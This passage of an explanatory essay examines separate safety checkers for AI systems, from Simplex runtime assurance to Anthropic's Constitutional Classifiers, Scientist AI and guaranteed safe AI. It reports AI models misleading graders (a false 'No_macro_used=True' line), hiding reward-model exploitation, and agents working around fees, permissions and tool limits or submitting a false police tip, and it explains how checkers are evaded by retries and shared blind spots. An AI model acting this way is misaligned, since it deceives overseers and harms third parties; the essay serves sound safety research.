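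Computer scientists have since given "confabulation" a narrower meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to generate the text. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model might answer "KRAS G12C", which is correct, one time and "KRAS G12D" another. This definition is useful because researchers can test for confabulation by repeating the question. But it would exclude the model's explanation that it used the school method of addition if the model gave that explanation every time, even though this is the example in this section most like the interpreter.

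*Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* objects to both words because they presuppose a mind that perceives, or that takes some attitude to the truth. The objection is fair for the clinical meaning of confabulation, which includes sincerity, because none of these experiments shows that a model is sincere. But researchers can test whether a model's account of an output matches its cause without deciding what the model believes, because that question is about the computation.

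### Why an account can be wrong

For anyone designing a checker, the cause of a false account matters more than its name, because different causes need different remedies.

The part of the computation that produces the explanation may have no usable information about what caused the behaviour. This is the most likely interpretation of the addition example. Asking the model again or rewarding honesty would not supply the missing information, so a checker would need another source, such as the model's activations.

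In other cases, a model has the information but leaves it out of its account. The models that discussed a hint in their reasoning but omitted it from their answers clearly had the information. Claude Opus 4.1 probably had it too when it failed to report a planted concept without the longer explanation, since it succeeded more often with one. Better questions can help, as they helped people notice switched photographs, and so can training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to report planted concepts, including some that were not in its training.

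Training can also favour an explanation because graders like it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code, in a task. It used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. The tool behind these descriptions produces some made-up details, so the motive is uncertain, but the false line is in the output. Rewarding better explanations could make this problem worse if the grader can't check them against the facts. If developers trained the capable model to satisfy a checker that reads explanations, the checker would become such a grader.

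The same team tested whether activations can expose a concealed motive, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent had to find out why the model did odd things, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations sometimes identified the cause without access to its training data. The result depended on which layer the descriptions came from. Those from a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases.

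## Separate checkers in use: design and record

Well before language models existed, control engineers had to limit machines they could not fully verify. A complex controller may fly an aircraft better than a simple one, but nobody can test it in every situation. One answer is runtime assurance, in which a separate mechanism monitors the aircraft during flight and overrides any dangerous command. This mechanism works without access to the controller's internal workings or an explanation of its commands.

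### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is a common form of runtime assurance. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the system and needs no certification. Engineers certify the other two parts in advance: a baseline controller, which performs less well, and a decision module, which switches control between the two controllers.

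*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the controller being checked was a human pilot. A student lost consciousness during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft was shouting over the radio for the student to recover. The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system only had to detect that the aircraft was about to crash, and it needed no information about the mission or the pilot's condition.

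The decision module must act before the damage is unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but is no longer safe. It is safe only if it can still stop in time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes one way to test for this. The module works out what would happen if the complex controller stayed in charge for one more short interval and the safety controller then took over. For a car that would hold its speed during that interval, the test is:

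d − v × t ≥ v² ÷ 2a

Here d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, t the length of the interval and a the deceleration under braking. Suppose the car is 30 metres away at 20 metres per second, the interval is half a second and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second each second. If the module waited until the end of the interval, the car would be 20 metres from the wall but would need 25 metres to stop. The module therefore brakes now, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

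### Why the check has to be easier than the task

Driving well across a city is very hard, but this test takes one line of arithmetic. Simplex depends on that difference. If judging safety were as hard as doing the task, the decision module would have to be as complex as the controller, and engineers could not verify it either. A much simpler check gets no harder to verify as the controller becomes more complex. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers can update the controller without verifying the check again.

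Even in engineering, the guarantee holds only if the decision module and safety controller work, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes, and only if the physical model is accurate enough. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the main difficulty in designing such a system. Its rule is for a self-driving vehicle with an opponent nearby. The rule predicts where both could be over a short period and switches controllers if their paths might meet. The prediction assumes the opponent keeps its speed and direction, so a sudden swerve could make it wrong.

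The backup controller does not always have to be simple. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one of their examples, neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. This makes Simplex more widely usable, but it still needs a reliable test of whether a command is safe.

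The Simplex design is hard to apply to language models because no formula can determine whether a chemistry answer would help someone make a weapon. A checker has to learn from examples, so developers can measure how often it is right but can't prove that it always will be. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a Simplex-style design for machines that include large general-purpose models. The design combines properties that engineers have verified with warning thresholds based on failures seen in testing.

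Simplex also needs a safe fallback. For a chatbot, declining to answer usually works. For an agent that has moved half of a company's files, stopping may leave things worse than finishing or never starting. Hobbs and colleagues say runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller rather than replace it, and this seems at least as true when the fallback may not be safe.

### Constitutional Classifiers, first generation

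Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented separate checkers for a language model. They guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safety training, and focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules permit help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the chemicals most tightly restricted by the chemical weapons treaty. Anthropic used Claude models to turn the rules into example texts, then trained the classifiers on them.

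The 2025 version had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased computation by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that it also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

Judging requests and replies separately was a weakness, because the meaning of a reply can depend on the request. Anthropic therefore replaced both classifiers with an "exchange" classifier. It assesses the request, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context each time. The exchange classifier costs about 50% more to run than the first system, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for cheaper methods.

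### Probes compared with standalone classifiers

A checker can use less compute by reusing what the capable model has already computed. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with running a standalone classifier. Both kinds of classifier were trained on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. The standalone classifiers were language models that took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute to run as the capable model. The classifiers that reused its computation were linear probes and a copy of the capable model with only its last layer retrained.

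The way a probe combines its scores made a large difference. A probe gives every token a score, and a dangerous passage may be a tiny part of a long text. If three tokens in a thousand score 1 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.003, which is easy to miss. The better probe used a moving average:

new average = 0.5 × current score + 0.5 × previous average

Its final score is the highest value this average reaches. A single stray token with a score of 1 raises the average to 0.5, while three in a row raise it to 0.875. A short dangerous passage therefore raises the final score more than one odd token does.

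The plain-average probe did worse than even the smallest standalone classifier. The moving-average probe added almost no computation and did about as well as a classifier that used 2% as much computation as the capable model. Retraining the last layer matched or slightly beat the classifier that used 25% as much. Cunningham and colleagues had to use illustrative computation figures for their own methods because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret.

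They also tested pairs, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes some of it to an expensive one. The cost is:

total cost = cost of screening + share passed on × cost of the expensive classifier

If screening every prompt takes 0.1% of the capable model's compute, and 5% of prompts go on to a second classifier that uses as much compute as the capable model, the total is 5.1% of the capable model's compute. The best pairs of classifiers reduce compute more than tenfold without making detection significantly worse.

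These results come from fixed test prompts. Some were real attempts to break other Claude models, but the people who wrote them did not know about the probes, so they were not trying to defeat them. The study shows that probes perform well for the compute they use, but it gives little evidence of how well they would work against someone determined to evade them.

Cunningham and colleagues also explain why they did not train the capable model to do the classification. Doing so might have harmed its other abilities, complicated its training and made the safeguard harder to update. These practical reasons for separate weights would apply even if the checker had exactly the same blind spots as the capable model.

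### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* combines the exchange classifier with a probe. The version that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as follows:

1. A probe reads Sonnet's activations at every layer while Sonnet processes the request and writes its reply, and it keeps a running score for harm.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the conversation continues. This happens in about 94.5% of cases.
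3. If the score passes the threshold, a stronger classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both sides of the conversation.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

A high probe score is therefore not enough to block anything. Suppose the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, where positive numbers mean "probably harmful". The combined score is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.25, which is just on the harmless side. Because suspicious conversations get a closer look rather than a refusal, Anthropic can make the probe quite sensitive.

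Training a probe to judge a reply before it is complete is difficult because each training conversation has one label, harmful or harmless, but a harmful one may begin innocently. Ordinary training would push the probe to treat that innocent opening as suspicious. The team instead weighted each token by the exponential of its current score, so a token that scores 3 counts about 20 times as much as one that scores 0. Training then penalises the probe only slightly for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily for confidently flagging a harmless conversation.

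### Cost, false alarms and testing

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares the final system with three earlier designs. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Cost relative to first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, re-tested | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
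| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier alone, because the stronger classifier runs on only about 5.5% of traffic and the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic estimates that using the system to guard Claude Opus 4 would add roughly 1% to the computation required.

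False alarms fell by less than Anthropic's headline comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the first generation's 0.38%, which came from a sample of 5,000 conversations. When the team re-measured a first-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of queries, so a fairer comparison is 0.073% with 0.050%. Two of the intermediate designs had even lower refusal rates.

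A refusal rate of 0.05% is still low. Of every 10,000 queries, the probe sends about 550 to the second stage, and the system refuses about five. Anthropic measured this over a month of real traffic from December 2025 in a "shadow" trial, in which the system scored conversations without acting on them. When tested alone, however, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the standalone classifiers did, so biologists and chemists may meet far more refusals than the average suggests.

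The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Testers of the first-generation system had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, and four of these worked on all eight questions.

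At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four vulnerabilities on average. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least as good as the new system's would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The attempts were also not independent, since one person may try hundreds of variations on an idea. The questions and payments changed between some rounds as well. The final system is probably more secure than the original, but how much more cannot be determined from these counts.

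Anthropic's evidence for its classifiers is a failure rate measured while particular people attacked them for a particular period, whereas Simplex comes with a proof that a car can still stop. The classifiers give some support to the idea that judging is easier than doing, because a smaller model, Haiku, can help guard a larger one. But they cover a narrow subject with written rules, and a model that handles weapons questions well may still misjudge whether an agent should delete a file.

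### Which kinds of separation remain

The first generation had two classifiers with their own weights and training, and the authority to block. They read only text, so nothing computed inside the capable model could affect them directly. The separation was incomplete because Anthropic made the classifiers from its own language models and used Claude to write their training examples.

The 2026 system keeps separate authority and, in the second stage, separate weights, since Haiku's weights differ from Sonnet's. The probe also has its own weights, but they are useful only with the activations of the model they were trained on, so Anthropic probably has to retrain the probe for each new model.

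The probe has no information separate from Sonnet's, so it tends to miss the dangers that Sonnet misses. The stronger classifier could catch some of these dangers from the text, but it reads only the conversations the probe passes on, so the whole system misses whatever the probe misses. Anthropic reduces this risk by setting a low threshold for passing conversations on.

Despite this loss of separation, the probe and a standalone classifier worked better together than two standalone classifiers did. If two checkers each miss 10% of harmful conversations, they both miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% when they always make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the classifier's than the scores of two standalone classifiers agreed with each other.

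This suggests that reading a different kind of evidence can matter more than having a separate model. The standalone classifiers had separate weights but read the same text and learned from the same examples. The probe also learned from similar examples, but it read activations. The size of the benefit is somewhat uncertain because the team chose the best mixture of scores using the same data it used to report the result. But an equal mixture worked almost as well, so the benefit does not seem to depend on careful tuning.

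### Blocking an agent's actions

Constitutional Classifiers check text, and refusing a reply is usually enough. For agents, Anthropic has also built checkers for actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that monitors models during testing. It looks for attempts to aggressively probe or escape the test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it detects any of these, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

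The checker in Claude Code, by contrast, lets the agent look for another approach after a block. Each choice suits its setting, because a developer loses little when a test ends early, while a programmer would be annoyed if one false alarm stopped the whole job. But an agent that may continue can also propose another route to the same forbidden result, which the checker must recognise too.

### Restrictions that an agent worked around

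In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported cases of this kind of behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on their own web-fetching tool. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier that year.

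According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and found a way to query a state agency's database without paying the access fee.

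A likely cause is that training rewards agents for finishing tasks. A useful agent has to get past broken links, missing files and error messages. A fee or a refused permission also interrupts the task, and unless training penalises getting round it, the model may learn to treat it as another fault to fix. This explanation is plausible but not established, though it fits an earlier finding. In September, Anthropic assessed the more serious cybersecurity incidents and identified "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. It also found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, which is a good reason for a checker not to rely on the agent's own account of where it is.

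*Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the best-known case in the October report, which was a different kind of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching a description, although the page contained none, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general.

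Nobody had set a limit that clearly applied here, so Claude did not work around one. Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. A checker that enforced the written instructions might well have allowed the submission. One with a broader rule against sending false information to the authorities could have stopped it, if it acted before the form was submitted. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, by which time the police site had marked it as spam.

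These cases also show why the guarantee from Simplex is hard to reproduce for an agent on the internet. In an aircraft, engineers can place the decision module between the controller and the control surfaces, so that every command has to pass through it, however persistent the controller is. An agent with live internet access can often reach the same data or server by several routes, and a checker with separate authority can block only the routes it covers.

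In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing how it trains its models, but acknowledged that this training is not sufficient alone, at least in the short term.

The company has built new tools that blocked all the reported cases when it reran them. This test is necessary but easy, because the developers already knew what the tools had to catch. Testing by outsiders is more informative. In one such three-week exercise, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

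## Theoretical arguments for and against a separate checker

OpenAI can fix the gaps that Rein and Kaufman found. It is harder to say whether even a well-built checker could restrain a more capable model, or one that has learned to get past it. The arguments on both sides rest mostly on design proposals, proofs with strong assumptions, and simple arithmetic.

A separate checker has practical advantages. Training rewards the capable model for finishing tasks, which may make it more likely to approve actions that let it continue. Developers can train a checker solely to judge actions, and can test it on a fixed set of actions without running the agent. If the checker has its own weights and reads only text, those test results still hold after developers retrain the capable model, although the retrained model may propose actions that the tests didn't cover.

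However, a separate checker is not necessarily neutral. Most checkers in use are also language models, trained on the same kinds of human writing and with the same kinds of reward as the models they check. If that training produces unwanted goals, the checker may have them too.

### Scientist AI

Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build Scientist AI, a checker without goals of its own. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio writes that the checker would reject an agent's proposed action if that action was likely to cause harm. Its core is a predictor that estimates probabilities without preferring any outcome, much as a weather model forecasts rain.

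Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published a formal argument for its safety in July 2026. Their predictor, Q, takes a statement y and some context x, and tries to match this probability:

P(y | x, D)

D is a fixed set of training data, and P is the answer an ideal reasoner would give after updating broad prior beliefs on D. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its only target is P. An honest predictor can still be wrong when the data are poor.

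The design depends on distinguishing "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The training data record measurements, proofs and program outputs as facts, and nearly everything else as claims with a source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The predictor learns that the society said this. It must also assign a probability to each possible explanation of the statement, including that the Earth really is accelerating upward, and it should assign a much higher probability to a mistaken belief. An ordinary language model learns to continue such a text in the same style, so it might pick up the writers' goals and biases.

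This distinction would be useful in a checker. If an agent writes that a command is harmless, the checker should treat the sentence as something the agent wrote, and then estimate separately whether that is true.

It is not yet clear whether the distinction between claims and facts will work in practice. Most human writing consists of claims, so the predictor would see few direct facts about politics or relationships. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn about these subjects anyway, because one underlying fact can explain many different people's statements, but they present this as a premise to test. They also describe what sorting the data must achieve but don't give a finished method for doing it.

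### Predictions without rewards for their consequences

The other main requirement, which Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance, concerns training. Developers may penalise the predictor for differing from the ideal answer, but never reward it for what happens after they release a prediction. They may not even choose between two versions by checking which made fewer errors in use. A forecast of a price can move the price, so a predictor selected that way might come to make forecasts that bring about the outcomes they predict.

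The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time, with odds that depend on the published forecast. A predictor could steer the marker to a spot on the right by forecasting "right" whenever the marker is short of the spot and "left" whenever it is past it. A consequence-invariant predictor cannot do this, because it has to treat mirror-image futures alike. But it could still steer the marker back to its starting point, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real situation has, which the paper does not analyse.

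Any use of consequences happens in ordinary code outside the predictor. The designers define a harmful event H, and the code compares its probability with and without the proposed output:

increase in risk = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds of harm rise by about 0.70. The code withholds the answer if the increase reaches a set limit.

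### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Even with an honest objective, training could by accident produce a predictor that underrates harm. The main theorem limits the chance of this:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues define R by sorting all the predictors that could exist before training into bands with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

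Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many matching mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could cause severe psychological harm to 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

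However, the argument that R is small does need the mistakes to be something like independent, and a single fault could cause all 10,000. A predictor with a wrong theory of how people become dependent on chatbots would underrate all of those messages. Bengio and colleagues answer that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band. This helps only if dangerous predictors are also rare in that band, because R is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst band.

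Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not show that R is small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training never searches for harmful outcomes. Their argument is plausible, but it is about training processes in general and is not based on measurements of a particular one.

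The case also assumes that nobody has engineered the data or the starting beliefs to produce harm, and that an ideal predictor behind the same safeguard would be safe. The second assumption is open to question because the effects of many releases, each acceptable on its own, can add up. Suppose the chance of harm starts at one in a million, and each release raises the log-odds by 0.1, just under the limit. If the effects add, 100 releases raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and brings the chance of harm to about 2%.

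LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data or computation, hostile inputs, and agents built on top of the predictor.

Two of these exclusions matter a great deal for a checker. It is likely to make honest mistakes because an agent's actions may be hard to judge, and it will receive hostile inputs from an agent that is trying to get an action approved. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a checker could have no stake in the outcome, but it is little evidence of how well the checker would judge. An earlier paper from Bengio's group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), left open whether such a safeguard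 would be enough if the agent hid its goals, and suggested that stronger guarantees would require limits on the agent's own design.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal tries to prove that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI system's outputs would do.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
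- A verifier checks that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

This extends the logic of runtime assurance in aircraft to much less predictable settings. It would suit a DNA synthesizer, for example, if engineers could prove that the machine cannot produce certain pathogens. Proving that a chatbot will never give harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the person and the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. At level 2, an opaque AI system interprets a rule written in ordinary language, which is roughly how today's classifiers work.

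A safety proof is also only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model has at most a probability e of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37%. Accurate prediction may not be enough either, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, the evaluation of plans or the execution of actions (Yu, 2026, *Towards Safe World Models*).

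Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a good answer to the claim that the world is too chaotic to model, but it does not show that people could build and check such a model before anyone builds the dangerous system.

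The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this idea. Its original aim in early 2024 was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verifiable "gatekeeper" (*Safeguarded AI programme thesis*). ARIA planned to spend £18 million on the machine learning this required (*Safeguarded AI*), but stopped that part of the programme because it had come to expect many of the capabilities to arrive soon without its help (ARIA, 2025). ARIA says that its core mission, a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI, is unchanged, but that the first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. These are sensible places to start because specifying what secure software must do is much easier than defining harm.

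### The nearest unblocked strategy

A checker can block an action without changing the goal that led to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues that a system with an unchanged goal will tend to find the most similar action that is still allowed. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI that programmers have told to make people happy. When the programmers forbid its plan to give people heroin, it turns to cocaine, then to a new drug that the rules don't list, then to paying humans to administer heroin, and later to an advertising campaign.

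The argument applies only to a system that searches for ways to reach a goal in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the bad options. That excludes noughts and crosses, where a programmer can inspect every square, but includes an agent on the open internet. Some of the Claude incidents in October 2026, such as the query that avoided a database fee, look like mild examples.

Repeated attempts also make a good checker less reliable. If it misses 5% of harmful actions and an agent tries 20 independent routes to the same harmful result, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the system hands over to a person after three blocks, as Claude Code does, the chance falls to about 14%. Limiting retries is therefore an easy and effective way to address part of the problem, as long as the checker recognises the attempts and the agent cannot start again in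 a new session.

Yudkowsky's own remedy is to list permitted actions instead of forbidden ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports this approach with a proof that no finite list of forbidden programs can cover every dangerous one, and that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs and nothing else. A checker can still block all dangerous programs if it also blocks some harmless ones, as a short list of permitted actions does. This makes the agent less useful, which may be acceptable in a bank's payment system but not in a general assistant.

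A checker could also judge consequences, as Scientist AI is supposed to, so that it rejects heroin and cocaine for the same reason. Its reliability would then depend on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that could withstand optimisation, meaning a determined search for loopholes, would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They say that their definition can be imperfect because training does not optimise the predictor against it. But an agent whose actions are being checked might well search for harmful actions that the definition does not cover.

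Paul, a commenter on Arbital, objects that competent developers would not build a system that pursues one crude goal with a list of exceptions. Today's agents learn about human preferences from their training and usually refuse to do obviously terrible things. Yudkowsky's story is less realistic for this reason, but training that strongly rewards finishing a task can still create the same pressure on a smaller scale.

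### Why run a search for a way out?

Yudkowsky concludes more broadly in Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* that designers should never put themselves in a contest with their own AI. If an AI has an off-switch, they should first ask how to make the AI want to have one, and only then how to guard it. Similarly, a nuclear power station has a containment building, but its operators do not plan on the core melting down. On this view, if a checker regularly stopped an agent from doing serious harm, that would be evidence that something had already gone wrong with the agent.

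This is an argument against relying on a checker, but Yudkowsky still recommends building one as a fallback. He also admits that nobody knows how to satisfy the principle. An AI designed to want an off-switch may still want nobody to press it, and an AI designed to want people to be free to press it may try to influence their choice. Until someone solves this problem, developers who deploy capable agents need the fallback more than the principle suggests.

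### Whether a weaker checker can judge a stronger model

A checker less capable than the model it judges may not understand what it is approving. A programming agent could introduce a security flaw that only an expert would notice, or take a step that is harmful only as part of a plan the checker cannot follow. This problem gets worse if developers improve the model but keep the old checker, even though the ability to keep the checker stable is what makes separation attractive.

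Mathematics provides the best counterexample. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that finding a proof can be extremely hard, but that a few hundred lines of code can check one. They suggest making the capable system produce a proof that its output is safe. The checker could then stay simple however complex the other system became, as in the Simplex architecture. This works only where people can write down what safety means, so an agent that asks to email a customer cannot attach a proof that the email will do no harm.

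A checker could also block whatever it does not understand, but because harmful actions are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most of its blocks mistaken. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and a checker catches 95 of them but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 999 harmless actions, so fewer than one block in ten will be correct. A person who reviews these blocks may soon start approving them without much thought.

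A stricter answer is that the checker must be at least as smart as the agent. This is a reasonable aim for open-ended actions, but the example of proofs shows that it isn't always necessary. It may also not be enough, because an equally capable checker with only a few seconds and a short extract can still miss something that an agent has worked on all day.

The rule would also be expensive to follow. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview with Bengio, recorded in April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million and would need billions to train a model as large as the leading ones. LawZero also plans to adapt existing open models, which would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantees. If the best agents keep improving quickly, a checker that has to match them may always lag behind.

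### Shared mistakes

Even a very capable checker adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and an independent checker misses 5% of harmful actions. Then 1 in 20,000 of all actions is harmful and gets past the checker (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005).

Now suppose the agent and the checker share a blind spot that covers 40% of the harmful actions. The agent proposes these because it does not recognise the harm, and the checker passes all of them for the same reason. It still misses 5% of the other 60%:

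share missed = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.43

A harmful action then gets through about once in every 2,300 actions, more than eight times as often. The 40% is invented, but the table shows how strongly the result depends on it.

| Harmful actions in the shared blind spot | Miss rate for the rest | Total missed | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 1 in 6,900 |
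| 40% | 5% | 43% | 1 in 2,300 |
| 40% | 1% | 40.6% | 1 in 2,500 |

In the last row, making the checker five times better outside the blind spot makes almost no difference. Adding a second checker with the same blind spot would help almost as little. Developers should therefore focus more on making a checker's mistakes different from the agent's than on raising the checker's average score. Anthropic's tests of its probe suggested that a different kind of input may help with this more than separate weights do.

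Shared mistakes also limit the benefit of testing a checker on its own. If the developers or a related model write the test cases, they may leave out harms that neither the developers nor the models recognise. The checker would then score 95% in testing but catch only 57% of harmful actions in use.

### Training a model to please its checker

Developers may want to train the capable model on a checker's verdicts so that it learns to avoid blocked actions. But the model might learn to get the checker's approval rather than to do what its developers want. The difference is hard to detect because both produce the same behavior whenever the checker's verdicts are correct.

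Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

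| Snapshot | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot followed the grader's supposed preferences much more closely. The documents might have favoured one side without the researchers noticing. But when they tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular authority, it identified the right one. This is good evidence that training on rewards can make a model more sensitive to its grader. It is weaker evidence about finished products, which do go through safety training.

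Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a kind of grader, so a model could come to treat a safety checker the same way. The late snapshot mostly kept its promise when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, so a model that tries to satisfy a good checker may behave well while the checker is monitoring it and judging correctly. The model could still misbehave in cases the checker misses.

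In the earlier example with an independent checker, 100,000 actions include 100 harmful ones, and the checker catches 95 of them. If training removes only the kinds of action that the checker catches, the alarms stop, but the other five harmful actions still get through. The developers see a clean record, although the harm has not fallen. If the model instead learns to replace the 95 with versions that the checker accepts, all 100 harmful actions get through and the record still looks clean.

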